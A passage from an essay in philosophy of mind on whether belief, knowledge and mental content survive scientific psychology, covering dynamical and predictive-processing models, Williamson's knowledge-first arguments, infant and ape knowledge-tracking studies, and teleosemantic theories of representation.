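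This explanation uses paths through a space and doesn't need the word "belief". But it includes a state that carries information about the dots, and how the monkey uses that information depends on something else. If reading the shop's sign shifts Maria's brain activity in a particular direction, and what the shift makes her do depends on what she wants, then neuroscientists will have found her belief about when the shop shuts. The state-space picture is therefore compatible with realism about belief. It conflicts with Fodor's theory of sentences in the head, which is probably what Churchland most wanted to get rid of.

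### The governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder took a more radical model, the governor that kept James Watt's steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve. When it slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. The governor adjusts the valve without measuring the speed, comparing it with a target or calculating a correction, which are steps an engineer might build into a controller today.

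If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, *s* the speed of the spindle, *l* the length of the arms, *g* gravity and *r* the friction at the hinges, then

d²θ/dt² = *s*² sin θ cos θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt

The equation gives the acceleration of the arms at each moment. A second equation describes how the valve affects the engine. The arms and the engine are always changing each other. Van Gelder argued in 1995 that thinking might be a similar continuous interaction, better described by such equations than as a series of steps performed on representations.

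William Bechtel objected that the governor's arms do represent the speed. When the engine runs steadily, the equation reduces to cos θ = *g*/(*ls*²). With arms 0.4 metres long, a spindle turning at 7 radians a second holds them at 60°, and one turning at 6 holds them at about 47°, so anyone could read the speed off the angle. Van Gelder replied that this holds only when nothing is changing, whereas the governor regulates the engine while the speed is changing. Even if Bechtel is right, the arms have nothing like a belief, because an angle of 60° always sets the valve the same way and no separate desire could alter that.

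Dynamical theories have done well with some behaviour that psychologists used to explain by belief. If an experimenter repeatedly hides a toy under lid A while a baby of about nine months watches, and then hides it under lid B, the baby often reaches for A. Jean Piaget thought that babies of this age had an immature idea of what an object is. Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues explained the mistake without appealing to belief, by the effect of earlier reaches on the next one. Their explanation predicted that babies would make the mistake even without a toy, and would make it less if something about the body changed. In 1999 they reported that babies reached for the wrong lid when nothing was hidden under either, and mostly stopped doing so if someone stood them up before the change to B. Piaget's explanation gave no reason to expect these results.

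The reaching baby and the governor respond to things that are present, the lids and the engine. When Fodor booked his flight to Arizona for the following Tuesday, the flight could not yet affect him. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that van Gelder's model fails in such cases, because people plan around things that are absent, possible or non-existent, and something inside them has to stand in for those things. A dynamicist can reply that a system may keep going without outside input, and that its state on Friday may shape what it does on Tuesday. But if that state leads Fodor to pack, leave for the airport at noon and cancel his dentist, it is doing what a belief about the flight would do. Van Gelder allowed that dynamical systems could contain representations. Radical enactivists concede less, because they think that much of mental life has no content at all.

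Dynamicists' theories of deliberate choice tend to include something like belief, as Busemeyer and Townsend's decision field theory (1993) does. In this theory, a person's preference moves up and down as her attention shifts between the possible results, until it reaches a threshold and she chooses. This accounts for people choosing differently under time pressure. The equations contain one quantity for how good each result would be and another for how much attention it gets, which depends partly on how likely it seems to her.

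### Updating by Bayes' rule

Bayesian theories of the brain keep the word "belief" and give it numbers. Suppose Ann's credence that it will rain is 0.2 when she wakes, and that she then sees dark clouds. Where she lives, dark clouds appear on 80% of the mornings before rain and on 20% of the others. Bayes' rule gives her new credence:

P(rain | clouds) = P(clouds | rain) × P(rain) / P(clouds) = (0.8 × 0.2) / 0.32 = 0.5

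Dark clouds appear on 0.32 of all mornings. Out of 100 mornings, 20 come before rain, and 16 of those are cloudy. Of the other 80, 16 are also cloudy. So rain follows half of the 32 cloudy mornings.

Cells in the visual system might do something equivalent to this sum. According to *Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science* (2026), one testable consequence of the theory is that what we perceive should lean towards what we expected when the evidence is ambiguous. For instance, the hollow side of a mask looks like an ordinary face sticking out, presumably because we have seen so many ordinary faces.

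Predictive processing adds a mechanism in which higher levels of the brain predict the activity of lower levels, and the lower levels send back the errors. The brain can reduce an error by changing the prediction, which is perception, or by moving the body until the prediction comes true, which is action. In the strongest version, prediction is the only kind of state, so a hungry rat presses the lever because it expects not to be hungry and therefore expects itself to press. Karl Friston and Clark, two of the theory's leading figures, have called the result a "desert landscape", without goals, rewards or desires.

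This theory might replace desire rather than belief, but belief could not keep its old role, because part of that role is to combine with desires, which are not beliefs. The theory's great attraction is its breadth. Its mathematics shows that any living thing behaves as though it had a predictive model of its surroundings. That breadth is also a drawback when explaining Ann's behaviour, because a description that is equally true of a birch tree can't explain why she does things a tree doesn't, such as taking an umbrella.

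### One state or two

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that a single state can't serve as both a belief and a desire. Suppose my hand is by my side and I want it on a mug. According to the theory, my brain predicts that my hand is already at the mug and gives this prediction more weight than the evidence of my senses, so my hand moves and the prediction isn't revised. These weights, called precisions, are relative, so giving more to the prediction means giving less to the evidence.

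Suppose the mug is 40 centimetres from my hand, and my brain gives its prediction that the hand is at the mug nine times the weight it gives the senses. Before my hand moves, the brain's estimate of how far it has moved is the weighted average (9 × 40 + 1 × 0) / 10, or 36 centimetres. I should then be almost convinced that my hand had reached the mug. But people keep track of their hands as they reach, and adjust if something disturbs the movement. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) raises the same problem for speech, since we correct ourselves as we talk.

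Yon and colleagues also point to illness. Some people with an addiction expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel a powerful compulsion to take it. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel driven to do things they believe will have no effect. We can easily describe these cases if wanting and expecting are different states and one can occur without the other, but we can hardly describe them if the two are the same.

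Defenders have given two answers. One builds on the proposal that the brain gives priority to certain predictions and acts to make them true when they conflict with the evidence. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call these predictions first priors. This may well be how desires work, but it explains desire without removing it, because a state that we act to fulfil, and don't give up when the world fails to match it, has the direction of fit of a desire.

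Other defenders say that the models never did without desire. In the versions built for decisions, one set of probabilities describes what is likely to happen after each act, and another describes the outcomes that the agent prefers. The agent chooses the act for which the two differ least. A common measure of the difference is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of *q* ln(*q*/*p*), where *q* is the predicted probability and *p* the preferred one. (The full formula has a further term, which favours acts that reduce uncertainty.) Take Ann with her credence of 0.5 in rain, and suppose that an umbrella fails to keep her dry one time in ten when it rains:

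| | Predicted: dry | Predicted: wet | Difference if she prefers dry (0.9 dry, 0.1 wet) | Difference if she prefers wet (0.1 dry, 0.9 wet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the umbrella | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| Leaves it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

With the same credence in rain, Ann takes the umbrella if she prefers to stay dry and leaves it behind if she loves getting soaked. The 0.9 represents, as a probability, the desire that the ordinary explanation of why she took the umbrella leaves unstated. The theorist may call it a prior belief, but it doesn't change when Ann looks out at the clouds, whereas her credence in rain does.

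Yon and colleagues anticipated this possibility. They thought models that predict further ahead could restore the distinction, and they would welcome that, but they added that the theory would then no longer explain everything by a single principle. That seems right to me. Adams and Dickinson's experiment gives another reason to restore the distinction, since illness changed what the rats were after but not what they had learned about the lever. Any theory that predicts this result has to let one change without the other.

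### Keeping the word and changing the role

Whereas Skinner avoided everyday words such as "wants", Bayesian theorists have kept the word "belief" and changed its meaning. *Learned uncertainty* explains that in Friston's theory "beliefs" are probability distributions over states of the outside world. In this sense a patch of visual cortex can have a belief about the angle of an edge. Few people would count that among the things Ann believes, and she can't use it to decide when to go shopping. Frequent use of the word "belief" in a journal is therefore no evidence that its contributors accept folk psychology, just as Skinner's avoidance of "wants" didn't show that he had managed without folk psychology.

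*Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* (Dewhurst, 2017) distinguishes two senses of "folk psychology". In the literal sense, it is a theory of inner states that each have one proposition as their content. This seems to conflict with predictive processing, where states are graded and spread over many levels. The broader sense covers all our everyday talk about minds and doesn't seem to conflict with predictive processing. Dewhurst concludes that scientists can revise how they use folk-psychological concepts without eliminating folk psychology. For instance, a psychologist might keep "belief" for states that could pass Heyes and Dickinson's tests, and call what happens in the visual cortex an estimate.

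## Whether "knows" explains more than true belief

A psychologist who keeps the word "believes" could still give up "knows". The usual argument is that knowledge adds only truth and good grounds to belief, and that the truth of a belief makes no difference to what a person does. If Ann picks up her umbrella at eight in the morning because she believes it will rain, rain at noon can't affect what she did.

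Stich concluded in 1978 that "what knowledge adds to belief is psychologically irrelevant". Fodor likewise thought there could be no psychology of knowledge, because knowledge involves truth. Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, set out the reasoning behind such claims, which is that psychologists explain behaviour by its causes, and a cause has to act through something in the person's head. Colin McGinn compared minds to billiard balls, whose effects on each other depend only on what they are like where they meet.

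Quine had a different complaint, that the word is vague. In *Quiddities* (1987) he compared "know" to "big". We apply "know" only to true beliefs that people hold fairly firmly, but nothing settles how firmly, just as nothing settles how large a thing must be to count as big. He advised giving up the notion in science and philosophy and using its ingredients instead, such as truth and firmness of belief, but he was happy to keep the word in conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* quotes a 1984 passage in which he called it "useful and unobjectionable in the vernacular". This resembles his double standard for belief, but it is easier to carry out. Instead of saying that Ann knew it would rain, we can say that her credence in rain was 0.95 and that it rained.

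### Is belief any more in the head?

In *A State of Mind*, a chapter of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argues that knowing is a mental state, as believing and hoping are, and that it cannot be analysed as belief with other things added. He later recalled that some people found this approach wildly counterintuitive, while others thought it plain common sense.

One of his arguments is that belief has the same problem as knowledge. If Putnam was right about Twin Earth, what people believe also depends on things outside their heads. Defenders of belief usually answer by dividing it into two parts. One is an inner symbol, which causes behaviour, and the other is whatever gives the symbol its meaning. Williamson used three cases to argue that belief is not simply an inner condition plus an outer one:

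1. Tigers live in the mountains, and schmigers, which look just like them, live in the jungle. You have met both but remember only the animals in the mountains. You believe that tigers growl.
2. Tigers live in the jungle and schmigers in the mountains. You remember only the animals in the jungle. Again, you believe that tigers growl.
3. Your head is as it was in the first case, and the world is as it was in the second. You remember the animals in the mountains, but these are now schmigers. You believe that schmigers growl, and you have no belief about tigers.

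The third case combines the inner condition from the first case with the outer condition from the second. If belief consisted only of these two conditions, then in the third case you would believe that tigers growl, but you don't.

Magnus and Cohen reply that both parts must concern the same symbol. On a theory like Fodor's, you believe that tigers growl if a symbol is in your belief box and that same symbol means that tigers growl. In the second case, the symbol you have kept came from meeting tigers. In the third, it came from meeting schmigers, so the outer condition isn't met. This reply works, and it leaves belief with an inner part that can move the body. If knowledge also has such a part, the obvious candidate is the belief.

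### The burglar

Williamson also argued that knowledge can explain an action better than true belief can. In his example, as McGlynn (2008) retells it, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house, even though staying longer makes him more likely to be caught. We can explain this by saying that he knew there was a diamond in the house.

Suppose we say only that the burglar had a true belief that there was a diamond in the house. He might have been relying on a tip that it was under the bed, when it was really in a drawer. After looking under the bed, he would probably give up his belief and leave. A burglar who knew about the diamond would not have been depending on that false premise, so he would be more likely to keep searching.

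Williamson's claim requires that a burglar who knows there is a diamond be much more likely to stay all night than one who truly believes it without knowing it. For knowledge to be the better predictor, this difference in probability should also be larger than the difference between a burglar who has a true belief without knowledge and one who has no true belief.

Imagine 300 burglars, each in a house with a diamond. A hundred know about it, a hundred believe in it truly without knowing, and a hundred don't believe in it, though 5 of these stay all night for the silver. Everyone who relied on the false tip leaves after checking under the bed. Of the other believers, with or without knowledge, four in five stay. The result depends on how many burglars in the middle group relied on the tip:

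| | 75 relied on the tip | 5 relied on the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, of the 100 who know | 80 | 80 |
| Stay, of the 100 who truly believe without knowing | 20 | 76 |
| Stay, of the 100 who don't believe | 5 | 5 |
| Correct predictions if we expect only those who know to stay | 255 of 300 | 199 of 300 |
| Correct predictions if we expect all who truly believe to stay | 195 of 300 | 251 of 300 |

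Knowledge is the better predictor when most true beliefs that fall short of knowledge would be given up during the search, and the worse one when few would. So Williamson's example shows that "knows" can predict more than "truly believes", but not how often it does. Magnus and Cohen object similarly to his other examples, because they see no way to tell whether the difference is large enough without inventing implausibly precise probabilities.

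Another objection is that the search doesn't require knowledge. *Reply to Holmen on Williamson* (2009) describes an exact double of the burglar who is just as convinced that there is a diamond and behaves in the same way. The double's belief is false because of an extremely improbable quantum event, so he doesn't know. Williamson can accept this, because he claims only that knowledge makes a long search more likely. But the double does suggest that something both men share keeps them searching.

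### A belief that will last

Magnus and Cohen try to say what that something is, using another of Williamson's examples. A man knocks at our door and we hide, hoping he will go away. Williamson thinks the man is more likely to take offence if he knows we are in than if he merely has a true belief that we are, because our silence may lead him to give up a mere belief. Magnus and Cohen agree that this could happen if his belief rests on a bad inference, which he might notice while he waits. But if he still believes we are in after thinking it over, he will be just as cross whether or not he knew.

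They conclude that a true belief that will survive scrutiny explains his anger as well as knowledge does. They say the same about Williamson's case of a celebrity who commits murder in front of several people. She tries to kill the witnesses who know she did it, since those who merely believe it would falter under cross-examination. But a witness whose belief will hold up in court is as dangerous to her as one who knows. Knowledge doesn't guarantee that a belief will last either, because the man at the door could know we are in and then forget.

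Saying that the burglar kept looking because his belief was going to last may seem like cheating, since it hardly explains why the belief lasted. Magnus and Cohen answer that whatever will make the belief last is already present when the person forms it, and that a theory of how beliefs persist could describe it. For example, the burglar may have watched the owner carry the diamond indoors that afternoon, so finding nothing under the bed would not make him give up the belief.

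If a proposed substitute is not equivalent to knowing, Williamson's general method is to look for a case where the difference affects what happens. Such cases exist here, but they don't always favour knowledge. A stubborn burglar may have a baseless hunch about the diamond that nothing he finds will shake. He doesn't know anything about the diamond, but his belief will last, and he too will search all night. We can better predict how long someone will search from how durable his belief is than from whether he knows.

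Even so, "he knew" is a convenient explanation. We can often tell that someone was in a position to know something without being able to say what his belief rests on or what would make him doubt it. Knowledge would then be a real pattern by Dennett's test, because the word is a short description that improves our predictions. That is a good reason to keep using it in everyday life, but a psychologist could still replace it with a fuller account of the belief.

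### Tracking knowledge before belief

Whether or not knowledge adds to the causes of behaviour, people may think about one another's knowledge before they think about one another's beliefs. In *Knowledge before Belief* (2021), Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues reviewed evidence that they do. They looked for four signs that an animal or a person is tracking knowledge in particular:

- It credits others only with what it takes to be true.
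- It does not treat a belief that is true by luck as knowledge.
- It can credit others with knowing something that it does not know itself.
- It does not tie knowledge to one sense, such as sight.

The second sign excludes cases like John's. He believes he is carrying a house key because he put one in his pocket. That key has fallen out, but another, which he has forgotten about, is in a different pocket. His belief is true, but most people would deny that he knows he is carrying a key.

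Some of the evidence comes from apes competing for hidden food. In a 2008 experiment by Juliane Kaminski and colleagues, a chimpanzee was more likely to go for the better food if its rival had not seen where the food ended up. But it made no difference whether the rival had a false belief about where the food was or was ignorant of it. In a 2009 experiment by Carla Krachun and colleagues, chimpanzees and bonobos could see that a human competitor was watching someone hide food, but couldn't see which of two containers it went into. They tended to choose the container the human reached for, as if they took the human to know. When the experimenter had swapped the containers without the human seeing, the correct choice was the other container. Five-year-old children managed to choose correctly, but the apes did not.

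Similarly, monkeys look longer when a person who saw an object go into one box reaches into the other, which suggests surprise. If the object changed boxes while the person looked away, the monkeys look equally long wherever she reaches. Apes and monkeys also fail to predict what someone will do when that person's belief is still true but no longer counts as knowledge, because food was taken out and put back in the same place while the person couldn't see.

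From about six months, human infants seem to take account of what others have seen. If a woman can see two toys and keeps reaching for one, infants expect her to reach for it again. They don't expect this if something blocked her view of the other toy. At three, before they pass the false-belief task, children usually succeed on questions about who knows what. In one variant of the Maxi story, his sister takes the chocolate out of the cupboard, eats some and puts it back. Even children of four to six often fail to predict that Maxi will look in the cupboard, although his belief that the chocolate is there is true.

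Phillips and other colleagues had adults read short stories and decide as fast as they could whether a character "knows" or "thinks" something. People answered faster about knowing, whether the right answer was yes or no. French speakers did the same with "sait" and "pense". If we worked out what someone knows by first identifying what he believes and then checking that the belief is true and well founded, questions about knowledge should take longer.

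### What the evidence leaves open

The evidence about apes is less one-sided than this suggests. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues reported that apes of three species looked in advance towards where a person wrongly believed an object was. Phillips and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether the apes in this and similar studies represented a belief or used a simpler cue. The same doubt applies to knowledge, since an animal might track only whether its rival witnessed the latest event. But Phillips and colleagues also cite experiments in which chimpanzees and macaques drew the same conclusions from what others could hear as from what others could see.

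Bender and Gatewood, in *Knowledge is belief*, object that Phillips and colleagues start by treating knowledge and belief as separate kinds of state. Pierre Jacob, in *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?*, asks whether the state of knowing requires truth or only verbs such as "know" do. If only the verbs do, an ape that ignores false beliefs may have a limited way of tracking beliefs rather than a separate idea of knowledge.

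*Gettier cases revisited* suggests that knowledge is easier to think about because only what is real can be known, so we don't have to represent anything beyond the facts. That would explain why adults attribute knowledge so quickly. It wouldn't show that knowledge contains no belief, because we can recognise something without knowing what it contains, as children do with water before they learn about hydrogen.

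Phillips and colleagues also propose that we track knowledge mainly to learn from others, and doubt that the ability evolved for predicting behaviour. If a ball is in one of two boxes and I don't know which, learning that Sally knows won't help me predict where she will look, but I can ask her. If they are right, someone who replaced "knows" with "truly believes" would lose a good way of picking out informants, because a person who is right by luck may be wrong next time.

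### A bear chases a mouse

ManyBabies 2, a consortium of laboratories that repeats and extends research on infants' understanding of minds, has since tested the claim that young children track knowledge. It showed cartoons to 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

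In the cartoons, a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each lower exit. The mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. In one version the bear watches the mouse change boxes, and in the other it has gone away and sees neither hiding place. The bear then enters the tunnel and is out of sight for four seconds, while the researchers record which exit the viewer looks at. Someone who keeps track of what the bear knows should look more at the mouse's exit when the bear saw the mouse move than when it was away.

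Adults looked at the mouse's exit for about 58% of the time they spent looking at either exit when the bear knew where the mouse was, and 38% when it didn't. Toddlers looked at the mouse's exit less when the bear knew (about 56%) than when it didn't (66%). The data were about 21 times as probable under a statistical model that included this difference as under one that left it out. The toddlers' first looks gave only weak evidence of a difference.

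The researchers warn against concluding that toddlers can't tell knowledge from ignorance. In simpler scenes before the test, the toddlers had correctly anticipated where the bear would come out. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults looked back and forth between it and the watching bear, but toddlers mostly followed the mouse and may have missed what the bear could see. This explanation is plausible, though nobody predicted it beforehand. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of such projects, likewise concludes that larger samples can't fix every limitation of the methods.

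The study weakens the case that toddlers readily use other people's knowledge to predict what those people will do. It did not test whether knowledge comes before belief, because it included no comparison with false beliefs. Other work suggests that children understand the word "know" early. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reports that 27-month-olds already distinguished "know" from "think" in an eye-tracking task, and preferred the more certain "know".

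### Knowledge as a natural kind

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith defends the category of knowledge by appealing to biology instead of our concepts. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), he argues that scientists who study animal behaviour treat knowledge as a natural kind. A natural kind is a category whose members share properties for a common underlying reason, so we can generalise about them. By knowledge he means true belief produced by a reliable process.

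Kornblith accepts that belief is enough to explain a single act. To explain why a plover fakes a broken wing to draw a fox away from its nest, we need only say that it believes the fox is near. But he explains why plovers can form such beliefs at all by saying that the ability usually produces true beliefs about predators, and that birds with it raised more young. An explanation that mentioned only what the birds believed would leave out why the ability was useful to them.

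One can object that reliability and truth explain everything here. A plover that is right about the fox by luck saves its eggs just as one that knows does. Natural selection favours the ability because it is right often enough, and biologists can say this without the word "knows", as Quine recommended. Kornblith can reply that he means reliably produced true belief by "knowledge", so the biologists would still be describing knowledge. They would then have explained it without eliminating it, as physicists did with light. But John's true belief that he has a key may also come from a generally reliable memory of where he puts things, and he still doesn't know that he has one. Kornblith's category may therefore be a good one for biology without being quite what people mean by "knows".

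## Whether a theory of mind can do without aboutness

A psychologist who gives up "knows" can still say "believes", but beliefs are about things, and this is hard to fit into science. Ann's belief is about rain, but physics and chemistry don't describe anything as being about something else. In the 1950s the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived Brentano's thesis that we can't restate claims about what someone believes in purely physical terms.

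Chisholm and Quine both accepted this thesis but drew opposite conclusions. Chisholm concluded that a purely physical description of a person is incomplete. Quine concluded that talk of content has no basis in fact, which would leave much of what we say about one another with nothing to make it true.

Many philosophers have since tried to avoid both conclusions by explaining how a physical state could have content. They want to find out what content is rather than translate "believes", much as chemists found out what water is without asking what people meant by the word.

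Such an explanation can't rely on someone interpreting the state. Shea points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that the word "cat" plausibly gets its meaning from the thoughts of people who use it. If those thoughts got their content from other thoughts, and so on, the chain would never end, so some states must have content that doesn't come from other content.

### How a state can be wrong

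The simplest proposal is that a mental state is about whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If the proposal were right, her state would mean "cat or small fox", because both cause it, and she would not be mistaken. Every other apparent mistake would also add to what the state means, so nobody could ever be mistaken. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

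Philosophers usually discuss misrepresentation using the example of a frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark objects moving across its view. When one passes, the frog shoots out its tongue. In a pond the object is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a dark pellet flicked past it. The frog seems to have made a mistake, but if its cells mean whatever makes them respond, they mean "fly or pellet" and the frog was right.

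Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea each offered a better theory. Their theories disagree about the frog:

| Theory | What the frog's state means | Is snapping at a pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Probably "small dark moving thing", or just a pattern of light | No |
| Millikan | "Frog food" | Yes, if the pellet isn't edible |
| Neander | "Small dark moving thing" | No |
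| Shea | Roughly "fly" | Yes, at least if the pellet isn't edible |

### The information a state carries

Dretske began with the way smoke carries information about fire. On his definition, a state indicates a condition if the condition holds and, given normal background circumstances, the state makes that certain. Indication can never be wrong, because smoke without a fire doesn't indicate one. To allow for mistakes, he proposed in 1986 that a state means what it has the function of indicating. This seems to work because things can fail to perform their functions, as a diseased heart fails to pump.

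Dretske tested the idea on ocean bacteria with tiny internal magnets. The magnets guide them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud that contains little oxygen, where they thrive. If we hold a bar magnet nearby, we can lead them upwards to their deaths. This counts as a mistake only if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are still doing so correctly.

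The frog example raises the same difficulty. Suppose flies cause 95 of every 100 firings and drifting seeds cause the other 5. A firing then makes it 95% likely, but not certain, that a fly is there. The firing comes closer to indicating a small dark moving thing, and closer still to indicating a moving shadow on the retina. A pellet moving past the frog is a small dark moving thing and also casts a moving shadow on the retina.

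Dretske's solution requires that the animal can learn new signs of the same thing. Maria can tell that the shop is open from its lights, an "open" sign or a friend, and she can always learn another way. No fixed list of sights and sounds covers all the ways she could tell, so her state is about the shop. Philosophers dispute whether this works, and it wouldn't show that the frog's state is about flies if its fly detector is innate.

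### What selection preserved

Millikan asked how the rest of the animal uses the state. In her theory, the function of a body part is what earlier parts of that type did that led natural selection to preserve them. We can work out the content of the frog's state in three steps:

1. Find the system that uses the state. Here it is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue.
2. Find that system's function, which is to get food into the frog.
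3. Ask what had to be present when the state occurred for the system to do this in the way it did for the frog's ancestors. The answer is food.

The state therefore means that there is frog food here now, and a frog that snaps at an inedible pellet is wrong. To have this meaning, the state only has to have been right often enough to benefit the frog's ancestors.

Critics object that the frog's ancestors also gained nothing from an infected fly, or from a fly with a crow standing nearby, so the frog's state seems to mean "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan answers that nothing reaching the frog's eyes carries information about infections or crows. But the eyes can't detect nutrition directly either. She has to say that a small, dark, moving object is a good enough sign of food but not of safe, healthy food, though it may be almost as reliable a sign of one as of the other.

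Paul Pietroski made a related objection with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that they enjoy and that red things cause, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. According to Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf in that direction. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts that her theory gives the brain state this meaning.

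Neander's theory avoids this problem by basing a state's meaning on how the state arises. Natural selection favoured the frog's visual system for responding to small dark moving things, so that is what the state means. Selection can't have favoured the system for responding to nutrition, because it can't respond to nutrition. On this theory, the kimu likewise represent red. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls it by far the most developed theory of its kind.

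On Neander's theory, a frog can still make mistakes. One with a damaged brain may try to catch the experimenter's hand or its own legs. But a healthy frog that fills its stomach with pellets has represented everything correctly, so the theory doesn't explain why it fails to feed itself. Neander also meant her theory only for perception. Tomorrow's rain can't cause anything today, so the theory doesn't cover Ann's belief that it will rain tomorrow.

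### What explains success and failure

Shea first identifies an outcome that an animal achieves across varied conditions, and that natural selection, learning or the animal's own survival has stabilised. For the frog, this is catching flies. He then looks for the correlation that most directly explains how the animal achieves that outcome. The cells' firing correlates with small dark moving things, but this helps the frog only because such things are often flies. The correlation with flies explains the frog's success more directly, so the firing means that there is a fly at a certain place.

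Shea also suggests asking which correlation would help the animal most if it were stronger, though he admits this test can go wrong. Suppose small dark moving things cause 90 of every 100 firings, the other 10 are random, and four-fifths of those things are flies. The frog then aims at 72 flies per 100 firings. It would aim at 80 if its cells fired only at small dark moving things, and at 100 if they fired only at flies. By this test, then, the firings are about flies.

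Other states get their content from a structure they share with the world. Some cells in a rat's brain fire when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to become active together. The rat uses these links to plan routes, much as we use the distances on a map. If the wrong cells fire when the rat is planning a route to food, it sets off in the wrong direction, and the error explains why it doesn't reach the food.

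Shea accepts that the frog's state doesn't distinguish a fly from a flying nutritious object, so there may be no answer to whether the state represents an edible pellet correctly. He thinks we should expect this of such a simple system. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* (2020) that if we accept such indeterminacy, we would probably have to accept it for many states in human brains too, which would conflict with our best theories in cognitive science. Shea answers that a more complex system has more determinate contents, since its parts must have contents that make sense together.

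Egan (2020) raises a more basic objection in *Content is pragmatic*. She agrees that the frog's cells correlate with flies, food and small dark things, but denies that any one correlation is more direct than the others. In her view, Shea prefers one because it gives theorists a simpler explanation, so the content depends partly on their interests. She would keep the correlations and treat content as a convenient label for them.

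Egan is right that "fly" gives the most direct explanation partly because we asked how the frog catches flies. But that question isn't arbitrary, because frogs that caught only small dark things with no food in them would have starved, however we described what they caught. The frog's history therefore rules out "small dark thing" as the outcome that selection favoured, even if it leaves both "fly" and "flying food" possible.

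These theories are still a long way from explaining human belief. They aim to settle which things a state is about, but they don't yet explain how Ann can believe something about Mark Twain and not about Samuel Clemens, who are the same man. Shea deliberately leaves beliefs aside, and nobody has given a clear account of how we think about democracy or quarks. The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that three philosophers with ties to Rutgers, where Fodor taught, said it was accepted wisdom there that the project had failed. The blogger thought it had partly succeeded. That seems fair, because the theories describe physical states that can be wrong by a standard that no interpreter sets. This weakens the case that we must choose between Chisholm's conclusion and Quine's.

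### Doing without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think correlation and function can't explain aboutness in most of the states that cognitive scientists call representations, a difficulty they call the hard problem of content. The number of rings in a tree correlates with its age, but the rings aren't true or false. In their view, giving a state a biological function doesn't make it true or false either, because natural selection favours responses that work, and a response can work without describing anything.

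The Brains Blog's *Radicalizing Enactivism?* describes the radical enactivists' proposal that cognitive scientists treat the states now called representations as signs without content, and reserve content for language. A frog would respond to flies because of its evolutionary history, and no state inside it would be correct or incorrect. The blogger objects that this leaves only a dispute about a word, and asks whether we may call the states "schmepresentations" instead.

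That objection is largely right about the frog. Egan, Shea and the enactivists could agree about what the frog's cells respond to and why those cells evolved, and we would lose little by leaving out "content". The rat is harder to describe without that term. To explain why the rat missed the food, we have to mention where it was and where it would have had to be for its route to lead to the food. That is very close to saying that the rat was wrong about where it was. Hutto and Myin accept that language has content, so their view doesn't count against ordinary belief in people who can speak.

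Stich had proposed only that psychologists ignore content, but Alexander Rosenberg denies that thoughts have any. In *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011) he asks how one clump of neurons could be about Paris. It doesn't look like Paris. A red octagon can mean "stop" because drivers interpret it that way, but if the clump worked like that, a second clump would have to interpret it, and would therefore have to be about both the first clump and Paris. That makes the problem worse. Rosenberg thinks the brain contains circuits that experience has wired to produce suitable behaviour, much as a sea slug's nervous system changes when it learns to pull in its gill. Human brains have vastly more of these circuits, but he thinks the circuits are of the same kind.

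Rosenberg's argument works against theories that need an interpreter, which Millikan's and Shea's don't. The frog's tongue mechanism reacts to the signal without interpreting it. Rosenberg also argues that natural selection never gives a state exactly one content. But a state can have content that isn't perfectly precise, just as some men are clearly bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald.

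### Can anyone deny all content?

Boghossian's argument of 1990 is aimed at views like Rosenberg's. Unlike the charge that eliminativists must believe what they assert, it concerns what would make their sentences true or false. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The reasons for denying that thoughts have content apply equally to sentences, since ink marks are no more about Paris than neurons are.
2. Someone who accepts those reasons must therefore deny that sentences have truth conditions, meaning conditions under which they would be true.
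3. She might say that every claim about what a sentence means is false. But a claim can be false only if it has truth conditions that the world fails to meet.
4. She might instead say that such claims are neither true nor false, like "Hooray!". But then she is contrasting them with claims that do state facts, and those have truth conditions.

On either option, the eliminativist relies on what she set out to deny. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that Boghossian had assumed the wrong account of language on her behalf. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, many eliminativists would reject the idea that sentences work by having truth conditions. They would then need another theory of language, and Devitt and Rey argue that the difficulty of providing one shows eliminativism to be implausible but not incoherent.

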